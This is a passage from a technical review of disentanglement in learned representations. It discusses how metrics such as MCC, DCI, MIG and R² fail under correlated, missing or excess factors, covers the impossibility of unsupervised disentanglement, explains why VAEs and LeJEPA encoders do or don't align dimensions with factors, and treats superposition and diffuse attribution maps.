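At a correlation of 0.9, the two brightnesses are nearly the same number, so a weighted sum of them correlates strongly with both, and encoder C looks almost as good as encoder A. Encoder B is an exception because its output v subtracts one brightness from the other, which leaves little when they are nearly equal. It is a counterexample to Joshi and colleagues' claim that the MCC of a mixed encoder approaches 1 as the correlation becomes extreme. In their experiments with random mixtures, however, MCC did rise with the correlation, and the error grew with the number of factors.

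Other scores fail in the opposite direction by rating encoders too low. With ten factors, DCI disentanglement fell to near zero for even moderately mixed encoders, making it hard to distinguish them from encoders that recover nothing. With five or more factors, the MIG of a perfect encoder fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99.

For correlated factors, Joshi and colleagues recommend R², which changes little with the correlation. But linear R² is 1 for all three encoders in the table, so it can't support a claim about single dimensions. Where researchers control how the images are made, a better remedy is to compute the scores on new images in which the factors vary independently, so that the correlation no longer affects the scores. However, the encoder may behave differently on unusual combinations of factors.

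### Missing and redundant factors

An encoder with fewer dimensions than factors may or may not have lost information. In the electric circuit from the previous section, temperature T and current I determine the resistance, R = R₀(1 + αT), and the voltage, V = IR, where R₀ and α are constants. An encoder that outputs only T and I has lost no information. An encoder that outputs only T and R also has two dimensions, but it has lost the current and the voltage.

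Joshi and colleagues tested a version of MCC that averages only over the factors that have a matching dimension, and this version is 1 for both encoders. In an experiment with ten independent factors, it stayed at 1.0 even when the encoder kept only one. R² was close to the share of factors retained, so it reflected the loss.

Part of this failure comes from how MCC is averaged. Dividing by the total number of factors, as in the formula in the previous section, would give 0.1 for the encoder that keeps one factor in ten. But both circuit encoders would get 0.5, so the score still wouldn't show which had lost information.

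The results for DCI disentanglement are less clear. The measured score declined steadily as Joshi and colleagues dropped factors, but a proof in their appendix implies that it should approach 1 with unlimited data. A factor that no dimension predicts has zero importance everywhere, so it drops out of the weighted average. In an earlier two-dimensional example from Sepliarskaia and colleagues, the score was 0.957 even though one dimension captured its factor fully and the other captured almost nothing. DCI disentanglement is therefore not a reliable check for missing factors, but DCI's informativeness score should fall when they are missing.

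Scores that use a probe handle some redundant factors correctly but not others. When the dropped factor was the cube of one that the encoder kept, R² and DCI disentanglement stayed near 1, as they should. But when the dropped factor depended jointly on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, both scores fell as if the encoder had lost an independent factor. The fall in scores may depend on the probe and on the experiment's 1,000 samples, since a flexible probe with enough data can learn a product.

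Redundancy can also lower the score of an encoder that copies every factor exactly. In the circuit, the dimensions for temperature and resistance each predict both factors. If a DCI probe splits importance equally between the factors, each of these two dimensions scores 1 − ln 2/ln 4 = 0.5 instead of 1. Joshi and colleagues measured such a drop, which persisted with more samples but shrank as the number of factors grew from 5 to 20.

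### Many more dimensions than factors

Many current encoders have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the list of known factors is short. Joshi and colleagues constructed encoders in which every dimension is a linear mixture of five factors. The DCI disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 when there were 1.5 times as many dimensions as factors to about 0.80 when there were ten times as many, although the dimensions were as mixed as before.

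This is probably because a few of the many mixtures happen to lie close to a single factor. For example, if 20 dimensions combine a and b at evenly spaced angles, at least one has a correlation above 0.99 with a, and another with b. The probe can use just those few, and DCI gives little weight to dimensions the probe doesn't use. A high score for such an encoder can therefore mean that a few dimensions are nearly pure while most remain mixed.

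Conversely, MCC can be too low for a disentangled representation. Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over its own group of dimensions, such as its sine and cosine, so that no dimension depended on more than one factor. MCC still fell from about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor to about 0.65 with ten, because it matches each factor with only one dimension. DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1.

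*An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) found similar disagreements between scores for a trained encoder. It tested BYOL, which resembles contrastive training but does not compare different images. On photographs of small objects, the 1,000-dimension BYOL encoder scored 51 out of 100 on DCI disentanglement, while the VAEs scored at most 35. On MIG, the BYOL encoder scored 3, while several VAEs scored about 25.

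The paper attributes the high DCI score partly to the boosted trees used to estimate importance, which tend to produce sparse tables. It attributes the low MIG to the difficulty of one dimension standing out among many. But before computing MIG, the researchers compressed the 1,000 dimensions to ten with principal component analysis, which forms linear combinations of them. This could have mixed dimensions that were separate, so the low MIG is weaker evidence about the original encoder.

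### A high score for pure noise

The last failure affects latent vectors that contain no information at all. Joshi and colleagues drew random numbers, compared them with unrelated factor values, and report an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many dimensions as samples. The cause is that MCC picks the best match for each factor, and the best of many chance correlations can be large. For m latent dimensions and n samples, the size of the effect follows in five steps:

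1. Scale one factor and one unrelated dimension to mean 0 and variance 1. Their sample correlation is roughly the average of n products. Each product has mean 0 and variance 1, so the average has a standard deviation of about 1/√n.
2. The chance that a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than t standard deviations is roughly e^(−t²/2), leaving out terms that change more slowly. Among m dimensions, about m · e^(−t²/2) therefore exceed that level.
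3. The largest correlation lies near the level that only one dimension is expected to exceed. Setting m · e^(−t²/2) = 1 gives t = √(2 ln m).
4. Multiplying by the standard deviation from step 1 gives a largest correlation of about √(2 ln m / n).
5. MCC averages one such maximum per factor. If there are many more dimensions than factors, the factors rarely compete for the same dimension, so the average is about the same size.

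The number of factors does not appear in the result. Adding dimensions raises the noise level slowly, and adding samples lowers it faster:

| Dimensions | Samples | √(2 ln m / n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.48 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.08 |
| 4,096 | 400 | 0.20 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the ratio of dimensions to samples determines the problem, and call MCC unreliable when this ratio is 0.1 or more. Their formula doesn't quite support that rule, because the first and third rows of the table have the same ratio, but the expected noise level is about six times higher in the first.

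The reported 0.83 is also hard to explain. The paper's comparison gives a theoretical value of 0.48 at the same ratio, which matches 10 dimensions and 20 samples. The paper attributes the difference to the approximation, which is poor when there are few dimensions and samples. But the largest of ten chance correlations from 20 samples averages only about 0.4, so the approximation error doesn't seem to account for the whole gap. The formula is good evidence that MCC has a noise level above zero, but the 0.83 shouldn't be applied to other encoders with the same ratio.

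R² stayed near zero for noise because Joshi and colleagues tested the probe on samples it hadn't been trained on. DCI disentanglement rose moderately when samples were scarce, and Carbonneau and colleagues found that it can also be too high with plenty of data. With eight factors, eight dimensions of noise and 20,000 samples, the lasso version scored over 0.3. The lasso's weights were tiny and its predictions poor, but DCI turns weights into shares, so small random differences between them still looked like structure.

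### How far these failures apply to trained encoders

The main limitation of the study by Joshi and colleagues is that it includes no learned encoders, so it shows that each error is possible but not how often trained encoders have the properties that cause it. It also leaves out discrete factors, such as shape in dSprites, and encoders with random outputs, such as a VAE whose latent values are sampled.

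Many published scores for small VAEs come from conditions in which the metrics fail only mildly. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC, DCI and R² reliable when the factors are independent, there are as many dimensions as factors, and there are enough samples. MCC and DCI still separated mixed encoders from disentangled ones when there were twice as many dimensions as factors, the same ratio as in a ten-dimension VAE trained on the five factors of dSprites. The risk of a wrong verdict is greater for wide encoders trained on natural data, where the factors are usually correlated and labels are scarce.

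Current tools for such encoders report several scores together. In *Latent Verse*, Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues (2026) present software that calculates DCI, MIG, SAP and a measure of dependence between dimensions. They applied it to encoders of heart recordings and heart scans from UK Biobank, a large health database. Information about the PQ interval, a timing within the heartbeat, was concentrated in fewer dimensions for the recordings than for the scans. That result helps locate the information, but it doesn't rule out that those dimensions also encode other properties of the heart.

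### How to report a score

Joshi and colleagues give a checklist for avoiding these errors. Combined with the other results, it suggests the following procedure:

1. **State what the encoder is supposed to recover.** The options are the equivalence classes from the previous section, such as the factors up to reordering and rescaling, or up to any invertible linear mixture. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) follows this practice. It uses MCC where its theory promises individual factors, and R² where its theory promises only the subspace that contains them. A claim about single dimensions needs the first kind of evidence.
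2. **Describe the factors and the dimensions.** Report the number of each, the correlations between factors, and any factor that others determine. If the encoder has more dimensions than factors, compare it only with encoders of the same size.
3. **Use many more samples than dimensions.** In the constructed tests with five factors, MCC usually settled by 100 samples, while DCI needed at least 500. Wide encoders need more, and the formula above gives a first estimate for MCC.
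4. **Compute the same scores for noise.** A simple way is to shuffle the latent vectors so that each is paired with the factor values of a different image. The result is not always close to zero. In *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023), random vectors had a FactorVAE score of 0.33, and an encoder that rotated the factors without losing information scored 0.34.
5. **Compute them for an untrained encoder too.** Unlike noise, an untrained encoder's output still depends on the image. On dSprites, *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* reports a FactorVAE score of 61.4 out of 100 for a 1,000-dimension encoder with random weights. Three kinds of trained VAE with ten dimensions scored 59 to 60.
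6. **Report at least one score for each property, with the results for each factor and dimension.** A low R² for one factor reveals that the encoder has dropped it, which an average over many factors can hide. The full table of dimensions against factors shows whether a high DCI score describes most of the dimensions or only the few that the probe used.

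## Why training leaves latent dimensions mixed

The simplest reason training can leave latent dimensions mixed is that many training losses have exactly the same value whether or not an encoder mixes the factors. In the six-pixel example, these losses are equal for encoder A, which outputs the factors a, b and g, and encoder B, which replaces a and b with u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

### Rotations that the data cannot rule out

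Because a and b are independent standard normal variables, their joint density is

p(a, b) = (1/2π) · e^(−(a² + b²)/2).

The density of (a, b) depends only on a² + b², the squared distance from the origin. Since u² + v² = a² + b², the pair (u, v) has the same density. Encoders A and B also both allow perfect reconstruction, so any loss that depends only on the reconstruction and the distribution of the outputs is the same for both.

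Encoder B rotates a and b by 45°, but any other angle θ would work equally well. The outputs a cos θ + b sin θ and b cos θ − a sin θ are independent standard normal variables for any θ, but they separate the two objects only when θ is a multiple of 90°. A random angle lies within 10° of such a multiple 22% of the time, and nearly aligned rotations are even rarer with more factors.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that no criterion based only on the distribution of the latent vector can detect the rotation. Detecting it requires other evidence, such as how the pixels depend on each latent dimension, which some of the methods in "Methods that align dimensions with factors" use.

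### The impossibility theorem

The problem also arises with variables that aren't normal. If a and b were uniform between 0 and 1, their values would fill a square, and a 45° rotation would be easy to detect because it would turn the square into a diamond. But Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that a nonlinear encoder can mix a and b without changing their distribution.

Their theorem covers any two or more independent factors s₁, …, s_d that have a probability density. For any such factors, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f with two properties:

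- f(s) has the same distribution as s.
- Every component of f(s) depends on every factor, in the sense that ∂f_i/∂s_j is non-zero almost everywhere.

The proof constructs these functions from a rotation:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal variable.
3. Multiply the resulting vector by a rotation or reflection matrix that has no zero entries.
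4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1.

With two uniform factors and encoder B's matrix, the values (0.9, 0.5) become (1.28, 0) in step 2, (0.91, 0.91) in step 3 and (0.82, 0.82) in step 4. If the second factor then rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the output becomes (0.96, 0.5), so changing one factor has changed both outputs. Yet over the whole data set the outputs are still uniform and independent, so they fill the same square as the factors.

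Suppose that an encoder recovers s perfectly. A different generating process could draw f(s) as its factors, convert them back to s and render the same images with the same probabilities. Relative to that process, the encoder's latent dimensions are completely mixed. A training method that receives only images can't determine which process produced them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* adds that even an infinite number of images would not help.

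The result builds on independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for recovering independent sources from their mixtures. When the mixing is linear, ICA can separate the sources as long as at most one of them is normally distributed. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear mixtures don't in general determine their sources. Locatello and colleagues see their contribution as explicitly constructing alternatives in which every dimension depends on every factor.

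The theorem shows that no method works for every possible generating process, but a method may still succeed on real data if the data have structure that a suitable model can exploit. Locatello and colleagues conclude that assumptions about both the model and the data are necessary. The model's assumptions have to single out one solution, and that solution has to be the right one for the data. The theorem assumes independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

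In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) present their work as a challenge to the impossibility result. They assume that different factors change the data in orthogonal directions, meaning that if we multiply two factors' changes at each pixel, the products sum to zero. Under some further technical conditions, they prove that independent factors can be recovered, up to reordering and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each one, provided that at most one factor is normally distributed. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because their proof adds the kind of assumption that the result shows is needed.

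The six-pixel data violate their conditions in two ways. The illumination changes the same pixels as each object, so its direction is not orthogonal to theirs. The two objects' directions are orthogonal to each other, but both brightnesses are normally distributed. The pixel changes for u and v, (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1)/√2 and (1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1)/√2, are also orthogonal, so orthogonality doesn't distinguish A from B.

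### An experiment with more than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also tested how often VAEs find the factors in practice. They trained six VAE variants, including the β-VAE and FactorVAE, that penalise information or dependence between dimensions. All used the same network architecture and ten latent dimensions. Each was trained on each of seven data sets at six regularisation strengths, with 50 random seeds per combination. The seed determines the initial weights and the other random choices in training. The data sets were dSprites, three versions of it with added colour, noise or background texture, and three sets of pictures of objects.

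"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" (Locatello et al., 2019) predicted models' disentanglement scores from their training choices. The choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in scores on average. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting could beat an unlucky run with a good one. No method was consistently best.

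This would matter less if people could recognise the good runs without labels. The researchers compared disentanglement scores with quantities available during training, such as the reconstruction error and the KL term, and found no clear pattern. They also compared the setting that had scored best elsewhere with a randomly selected model. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen setting did at least as well as the random model.

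| Setting chosen using | A random data set | The same data set |
|---|---|---|
| a random score | 54.9% | 62.6% |
| the same score | 59.3% | 80.7% |

A setting transferred across both data sets and scores was therefore barely better than a random choice. Reaching the 80.7% in the last cell requires labels for the target data set, and anyone with those labels could use them in training.

The methods mostly achieved what their losses reward. As regularisation increased, the sampled latent values generally became less dependent on one another. But the latent means generally became more dependent, except in DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation between the means directly. Noise likely contributes to this difference, because the samples of a nearly inactive dimension are almost pure noise and so look independent, even if the dimension's tiny mean closely follows another's.

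All the disentanglement scores except modularity correlated with one another, strongly on dSprites and two of its variants and mildly on the other data sets. MIG and DCI disentanglement agreed especially closely, as did the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores. In a longer study with over 14,000 models and eight data sets, Locatello and colleagues emphasized the disagreements more and found systematic differences between scores.

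The 2019 study also tested the common claim that disentangled representations let people train later models with fewer labelled examples. For each encoder, the researchers trained classifiers to predict the factors from the latent vector, and divided the average accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Encoders with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The researchers caution that few of their encoders were well disentangled, and that they tested only one kind of task. The *Commentary* cites other work that found benefits for fairness, abstract visual reasoning and robotics data.

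Disentanglement still depends on the random seed. When Simon and colleagues trained β-VAEs on Shapes3D with ten seeds, the DCI disentanglement score was 0.53 ± 0.30.

### Why VAEs often align with factors anyway

The lucky runs in which a VAE's latent dimensions align with the underlying factors would be hard to explain if every rotation were equally good. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traces the alignment to the noise that the encoder adds. This noise is independent for each latent dimension j, with standard deviation σ_j, so its covariance matrix is diagonal. The title calls the effect an accident because people chose this form of noise for ease of computation.

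The effect of the noise on the loss depends on the rotation. Let c_j = ∂x/∂z_j be the list of pixel changes that dimension j causes through the decoder, and let ‖c_j‖² be the sum of their squares. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Noise in the latent vector adds σ₁²‖c₁‖² + … + σ_d²‖c_d‖² to the expected squared reconstruction error, if the decoder is roughly linear over the range of the noise.
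2. In active dimensions σ_j² is small, so the KL term is approximately ½(μ_j² − 1 − ln σ_j²). A rotation doesn't change the sum of the μ_j². A fixed total KL therefore fixes the product σ₁² · … · σ_d².
3. For a fixed product, the error is lowest when σ_j²‖c_j‖² is the same for every dimension. Dimensions with a large effect on the image get less noise.
4. The lowest error is then d · (σ₁²‖c₁‖² · … · σ_d²‖c_d‖²)^(1/d), so the best rotation is the one with the smallest product of the ‖c_j‖².
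5. That product is smallest when the directions c_j are orthogonal.

Principal component analysis (PCA) also produces orthogonal directions. It finds the direction in which the images vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. In a nonlinear VAE, the argument applies separately around each image. On all five data sets that Rolínek and colleagues checked, the approximation in step 2 was within 3% of the true KL term for at least 90% of training.

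A linear VAE matches PCA exactly. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) explains that infinitely many rotations are equally good if the noise can have any covariance matrix, but only reorderings and sign changes remain if the noise is diagonal and the principal components have different variances. Allen's theory for nonlinear VAEs is weaker because diagonal noise promotes the conditions it requires only on average.

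In the six-pixel example, the PCA axes do not match the factors. The table below compares encoders A and B with a third encoder whose outputs are the principal components, scaled to variance 1. For this comparison, the noise budget fixes the geometric mean of the σ_j² at 0.01.

| Encoder | ‖c_j‖² for its three outputs | Product | Lowest error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (a, b, g) | 2, 2, 6 | 24 | 0.087 |
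| B (u, v, g) | 2, 2, 6 | 24 | 0.087 |
| PCA | 7.46, 2, 0.54 | 8 | 0.060 |

A linear VAE would learn the third encoder. Up to sign, its outputs are:

- 0.33a + 0.33b + 0.89g, which is close to the overall brightness of the image
- 0.71a − 0.71b, the difference between the objects
- 0.63a + 0.63b − 0.46g, which mainly reflects the contrast between the objects and the background

A person could name all three, but none of them is a factor, and two depend on all three factors at once.

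The cause is the overlap between the illumination and the objects. Without illumination, a and b would act in orthogonal directions, but encoders A and B would still tie because each object affects two pixels equally. If the first object covered three pixels and the second covered two, the product would be 6 for A and 6.25 for B, and the VAE would separate the objects. Diagonal noise therefore aligns dimensions with factors when the factors change the image in orthogonal directions and by different amounts.

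Experiments confirm that the diagonal noise matters for disentanglement. Rolínek and colleagues trained a β-VAE on dSprites whose encoder could output any covariance matrix. Its disentanglement score, an adapted form of MIG, was 0.12, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary β-VAE and 0.09 for an autoencoder without noise. Simon and colleagues replaced the normal distribution in a β-VAE's encoder with a more flexible one, keeping the architecture and training otherwise the same. DCI disentanglement fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D. The flexible distribution should make it easier to match the independent prior, so independence alone doesn't explain why VAEs disentangle.

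Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested the other half of the explanation, that the data sets happen to suit the method. They trained a network to make small changes to every image so that a mixed representation became easier to decode than a disentangled one, without changing the factors themselves. The table shows how these changes, and random pixel noise of the same maximum size, affected MIG for Shapes3D. PCL is a contrastive method that uses the order of images in time and has no VAE noise.

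| Method | Original images | Targeted changes | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The VAEs lost most of their disentanglement, but PCL lost none. On dSprites the targeted changes also reduced the β-VAE's score, from 0.23 to 0.07, but random noise alone reduced it to 0.14, so that result is less clear. Since Zietlow and colleagues designed the changes to make VAEs fail, the experiment doesn't show how often natural images have an unfavourable structure.

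The same work suggests that the random seed matters because different runs of a VAE may settle on different sets of axes with similar losses, some aligned with the factors and some not. Because the losses are similar, the targeted changes to the images are enough to give the mixed axes the lower loss.

### What a joint-embedding encoder recovers

Encoders trained without a decoder don't get this accidental help. The joint-embedding method LeJEPA trains an encoder to give similar latent vectors to related inputs, such as neighbouring video frames. It prevents collapse by pushing the distribution of these vectors towards an isotropic Gaussian, which stays the same when rotated.

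Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved what such an encoder recovers under ideal conditions. They assume a world with N independent standard normal factors s, which change between one observation and the next according to

s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) · η,

where η is fresh standard normal noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how similar the two states are. An unknown and possibly very nonlinear process turns s into an image. Let h(s) be the encoder's output for that image, with N dimensions and exactly the target Gaussian distribution. Then

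E‖h(s′) − h(s)‖² ≥ 2(1 − ρ)N,

and the loss reaches this minimum if and only if h(s) = Qs, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

The proof uses Hermite polynomials to split each output into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-degree parts. The part of degree k has correlation ρ^k between the two observations. With ρ = 0.9, a linear function of the factors has a correlation of 0.9, and a purely quadratic one has a correlation of only 0.81. Minimising the distance between neighbouring latent vectors is the same as maximising these correlations, so any nonlinear part makes the loss worse. The remaining linear map must preserve the Gaussian distribution, which leaves only rotations and reflections.

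The theorem implies that a linear probe can recover every factor, because each factor is an exact linear combination of the latent dimensions. But a single dimension need not match a single factor. Encoders A and B both reach the minimum loss, which is 2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 when ρ = 0.9, and so does every other rotation of a, b and g. Zheng and colleagues point out that a typical row of Q has no zero entries, so a typical latent dimension mixes all the factors. In a world with 192 factors, if the rotation were random, each factor would account for about 0.5% of a dimension's variance on average, and the most prominent factor for roughly 5%. The theorem implies only that the loss is the same for all rotations, not that training picks one at random.

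The theorem assumes that all factors change at the same rate, but this loss would not distinguish A from B even if the rates differed. Suppose a has a correlation of 0.9 between observations and b has 0.5. Encoder A's first two outputs then have correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, while u and v both have 0.7. Both pairs total 1.4, and the loss depends only on the total. The difference between a's and b's correlations is a clue to the right axes, but this loss doesn't use it.

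Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds with independent factors and additive noise, linear recovery is guaranteed only if the factors are normally distributed. In linear ICA, by contrast, normal factors are the ones that methods can't separate. The normal distribution lets LeJEPA undo the nonlinear process, but the distribution's symmetry also prevents LeJEPA from identifying the individual factors.

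In practice, training only approximately reaches the minimum loss. If the loss exceeds its minimum by δ and the covariance matrix of the outputs differs from the ideal by ε, then some rotation of the factors matches the outputs with an expected squared error, summed over all dimensions, of at most D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). For example, if ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, then D is 0.1 and the bound is 0.11.

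In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, linear R² stayed above 0.999 for up to 2,048 factors. At 4,096 factors it fell to 0.66, but larger training batches brought it back to 0.999. As with encoders A and B, these figures don't measure mixing in single dimensions.

The guarantee is weaker outside these conditions. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a normal distribution, R² reached 0.95. When the angles came from an agent carrying out a task, they were no longer normally distributed, the two joints changed at different rates, and R² never exceeded 0.5. The encoder did not recover the angles even up to a linear transformation, so rotating its latent space could not recover them either.

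The rotation is harmless for some purposes. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner finds the same best actions in the rotated space if its cost function, such as the distance to a goal, doesn't change under rotation. But a controller that adjusts one dimension at a time would change several factors at once.

### More features than dimensions

A rotation can in principle be undone, because there are as many latent dimensions as factors. But when a layer represents more properties of the input than it has dimensions, no rotation can give each property its own dimension. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) calls this superposition, and defines it as a layer of dimension n linearly representing many more than n features, where a feature is a property of the input that corresponds to a direction in the latent space.

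Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how it works. Give them directions 120° apart, like the spokes of a three-pointed star:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the latent vector is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, so the network recovers all three strengths exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the network recovers each feature at half its true strength. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

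The first latent dimension depends on all three features, and the second depends on two. Rotating the three feature directions changes how much each dimension depends on each feature, but no rotation can give every feature its own dimension when there are only two. Examining a single dimension therefore does not isolate a feature, even though each feature has a clear direction of its own.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small trained networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a set-up with many more features than neurons, in which some features matter more to the loss than others. The network can store more features when they are sparser, meaning that each is present less often. The networks arranged features in regular shapes, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons, and switched abruptly between storing a feature in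 superposition and not doing so. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, but the result prompted researchers to use dictionary learning to look for features in larger models.

Whether image encoders use superposition may depend on the kind of factors in the data. The brightnesses and illumination in the six-pixel example vary in every image, so none of them is ever absent from the images a two-dimensional encoder receives. Klindt and colleagues tested a similar case by training LeJEPA encoders with fewer than eight dimensions on a world with eight normally distributed factors. The encoders recovered about as many factors as they had dimensions and lost most of the information about the others, instead of representing all eight in superposition. The researchers leave open when such encoders begin to use superposition.

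## Why so many latent dimensions have diffuse maps

An attribution map can cover most of the image when the latent dimension mixes several factors, when it encodes one factor perfectly, or when it encodes nothing. A diffuse map is therefore not enough to conclude that a dimension is mixed, though people often do. Diffuse maps have at least six common causes, each with its own test, and several can affect the same map.

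### Measuring how diffuse a map is

To compare maps by more than eye, divide each pixel's absolute score by the total, p_i = |M_i| / Σ_k |M_k|, and take the entropy:

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i.

*Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same formula for cross-attention maps. H is 0 if one pixel has all the weight, and ln n if n pixels share it equally. We can read e^H as an effective number of pixels, since that many equally weighted pixels would have the same entropy.

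In the six-pixel example, encoder A outputs a, b and g, and encoder B replaces a and b with u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. The two pixels in each pair always have the same score, so the table lists one score per pair.

| Dimension | Gradient map, by pair | Entropy | Effective pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (one factor) | 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 1.39 | 4 |
| g (one factor) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 | 2 |
| u (mixed) | 0.35, −0.71, 0.35 | 1.73 | 5.7 |
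| v (mixed) | 0.35, 0, −0.35 | 1.39 | 4 |

The maximum for six pixels is ln 6 ≈ 1.79, so the map for u is almost as diffuse as possible. But you can't tell from spread alone whether a dimension mixes objects, because v mixes both and its map is exactly as concentrated as the map for a, which doesn't mix them.

Entropy also doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores or their location, so H stays the same if every score is doubled or the pixels are shuffled. If the scores are independent random numbers from a normal distribution, e^H is about 75% of the pixels in a large image, so a map of pure noise looks diffuse by this measure. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* sensibly uses entropy only to decide which maps to inspect.

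### The dimension mixes several factors

The gradient map of a mixed dimension overlays the maps of its factors. In encoder B, both a and b subtract the background. In u these subtractions add up, so the middle pair gets the largest scores in the map even though neither object is there. In v they cancel, so the background disappears from the map.

With many factors, such complete cancellation is less likely. If k factors had maps of equal strength and spread that shared no pixels, mixing the factors equally would multiply the effective number of pixels by k. If an encoder's loss permits any rotation of the factors, as LeJEPA's does, its dimensions could therefore have maps that cover almost everything that varies in the image.

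Changing one factor and encoding the new image shows which dimensions depend on that factor. In encoder B, u and v both change when either object brightens, so both are mixed.

This test requires images in which only one factor changes. When such images can't be made, researchers usually use a latent traversal instead. Vemishetty and Arora (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, trained several kinds of VAE on 1.4 million drawings of a square, circle or triangle that varied in size and position. They sorted the traversals into three groups, according to whether nothing, one factor or several factors visibly changed. Both an ordinary VAE and a β-TCVAE had dimensions in all three groups.

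They also found that some dimensions had a standard deviation well below 1, so a traversal from −3 to 3 would have gone far beyond the values the decoder normally receives. They instead traversed each dimension from 1.5 times its smallest value to 1.5 times its largest in a batch of 128 images.

Traversals can still fail to reveal mixing. Raising u brightens both objects together, which a person could easily describe as one factor, "object brightness". Only an image in which one object brightens alone would show that u combines two factors.

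### The dimension encodes something global

Some factors affect the whole image. Lighting changes the brightness of every surface, and moving the camera shifts every edge. An encoder can estimate such a factor more accurately by using many pixels. Suppose that each of 4,096 pixels equals the illumination plus independent random noise with standard deviation 1. One pixel gives the illumination with an error of 1, and averaging all of them reduces the error to 1/64. The gradient map of that average is uniform and has the highest possible entropy, even though the dimension depends on a single factor.

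In *A Controllable Appearance Representation for Flexible Transfer and Editing*, Jimenez-Navarro, Guerrero-Viu and Masia (2025) trained an encoder in which such dimensions are easy to name. Their training set has 98,550 computer-generated images that combine 30 objects, 365 materials and nine lighting conditions. The decoder receives the object's shape separately, so the latent vector only has to describe the object's appearance. In traversals, two of the six dimensions controlled hue, two controlled the direction of the light, one controlled lightness and one controlled gloss.

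The paper has no attribution maps, but lightness and hue change the object's whole visible surface, so a compact map for them would be surprising. The dimensions' names come from looking at the traversals. On the FactorVAE score, which the paper calls Z-min, the model scored 0.70 and the three standard VAEs scored 0.55 to 0.57, so its dimensions are better separated than theirs, but not perfectly.

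Occlusion maps are available for a similar case, a β-TCVAE that Klein and colleagues trained on photographs of skin lesions. They found that one dimension controlled skin brightness and another controlled lesion size. For a photograph of a large mole on light skin, the maps of both dimensions had fairly large areas of negative scores. A person who saw only these maps could not have told which dimension controlled which feature, but the traversals made this clear.

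The same intervention as before can distinguish a global factor from a mixture. A dimension that encodes illumination should change when the light changes, but not when any single object does.

### The encoder reads context in order to subtract it

A pixel can affect a latent dimension even if it is unrelated to the factor that dimension encodes. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a minimal example with two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is a disturbance. The formula x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so an attribution map would give both inputs equal importance, although x₂ contains no signal. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable.

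Encoder A does the same when it subtracts the background from the first object, which doubles the effective number of pixels in the map for a. Real images offer many opportunities for similar corrections, since an encoder that measures an object's colour has to allow for the light in the rest of the scene. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that various popular attribution methods systematically give suppressors non-zero importance. Choosing a different method may therefore not make the maps less diffuse.

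What helps is to ask which pixels vary together with the dimension across the data. Gjølbye and colleagues build on earlier work by Haufe, which converts the weights W of a linear encoder into a pattern

P = Σ_x W Σ_z⁻¹,

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the pixels and Σ_z that of the outputs. If the outputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, as in encoders A and B, each entry is simply the covariance between one pixel and one latent dimension:

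| Dimension | Covariance with pixels, by pair | Entropy of the covariance map | Entropy of the gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| g | 1, 1, 1 | 1.79 | 0.69 |
| u | 0.71, 0, 0.71 | 1.39 | 1.73 |
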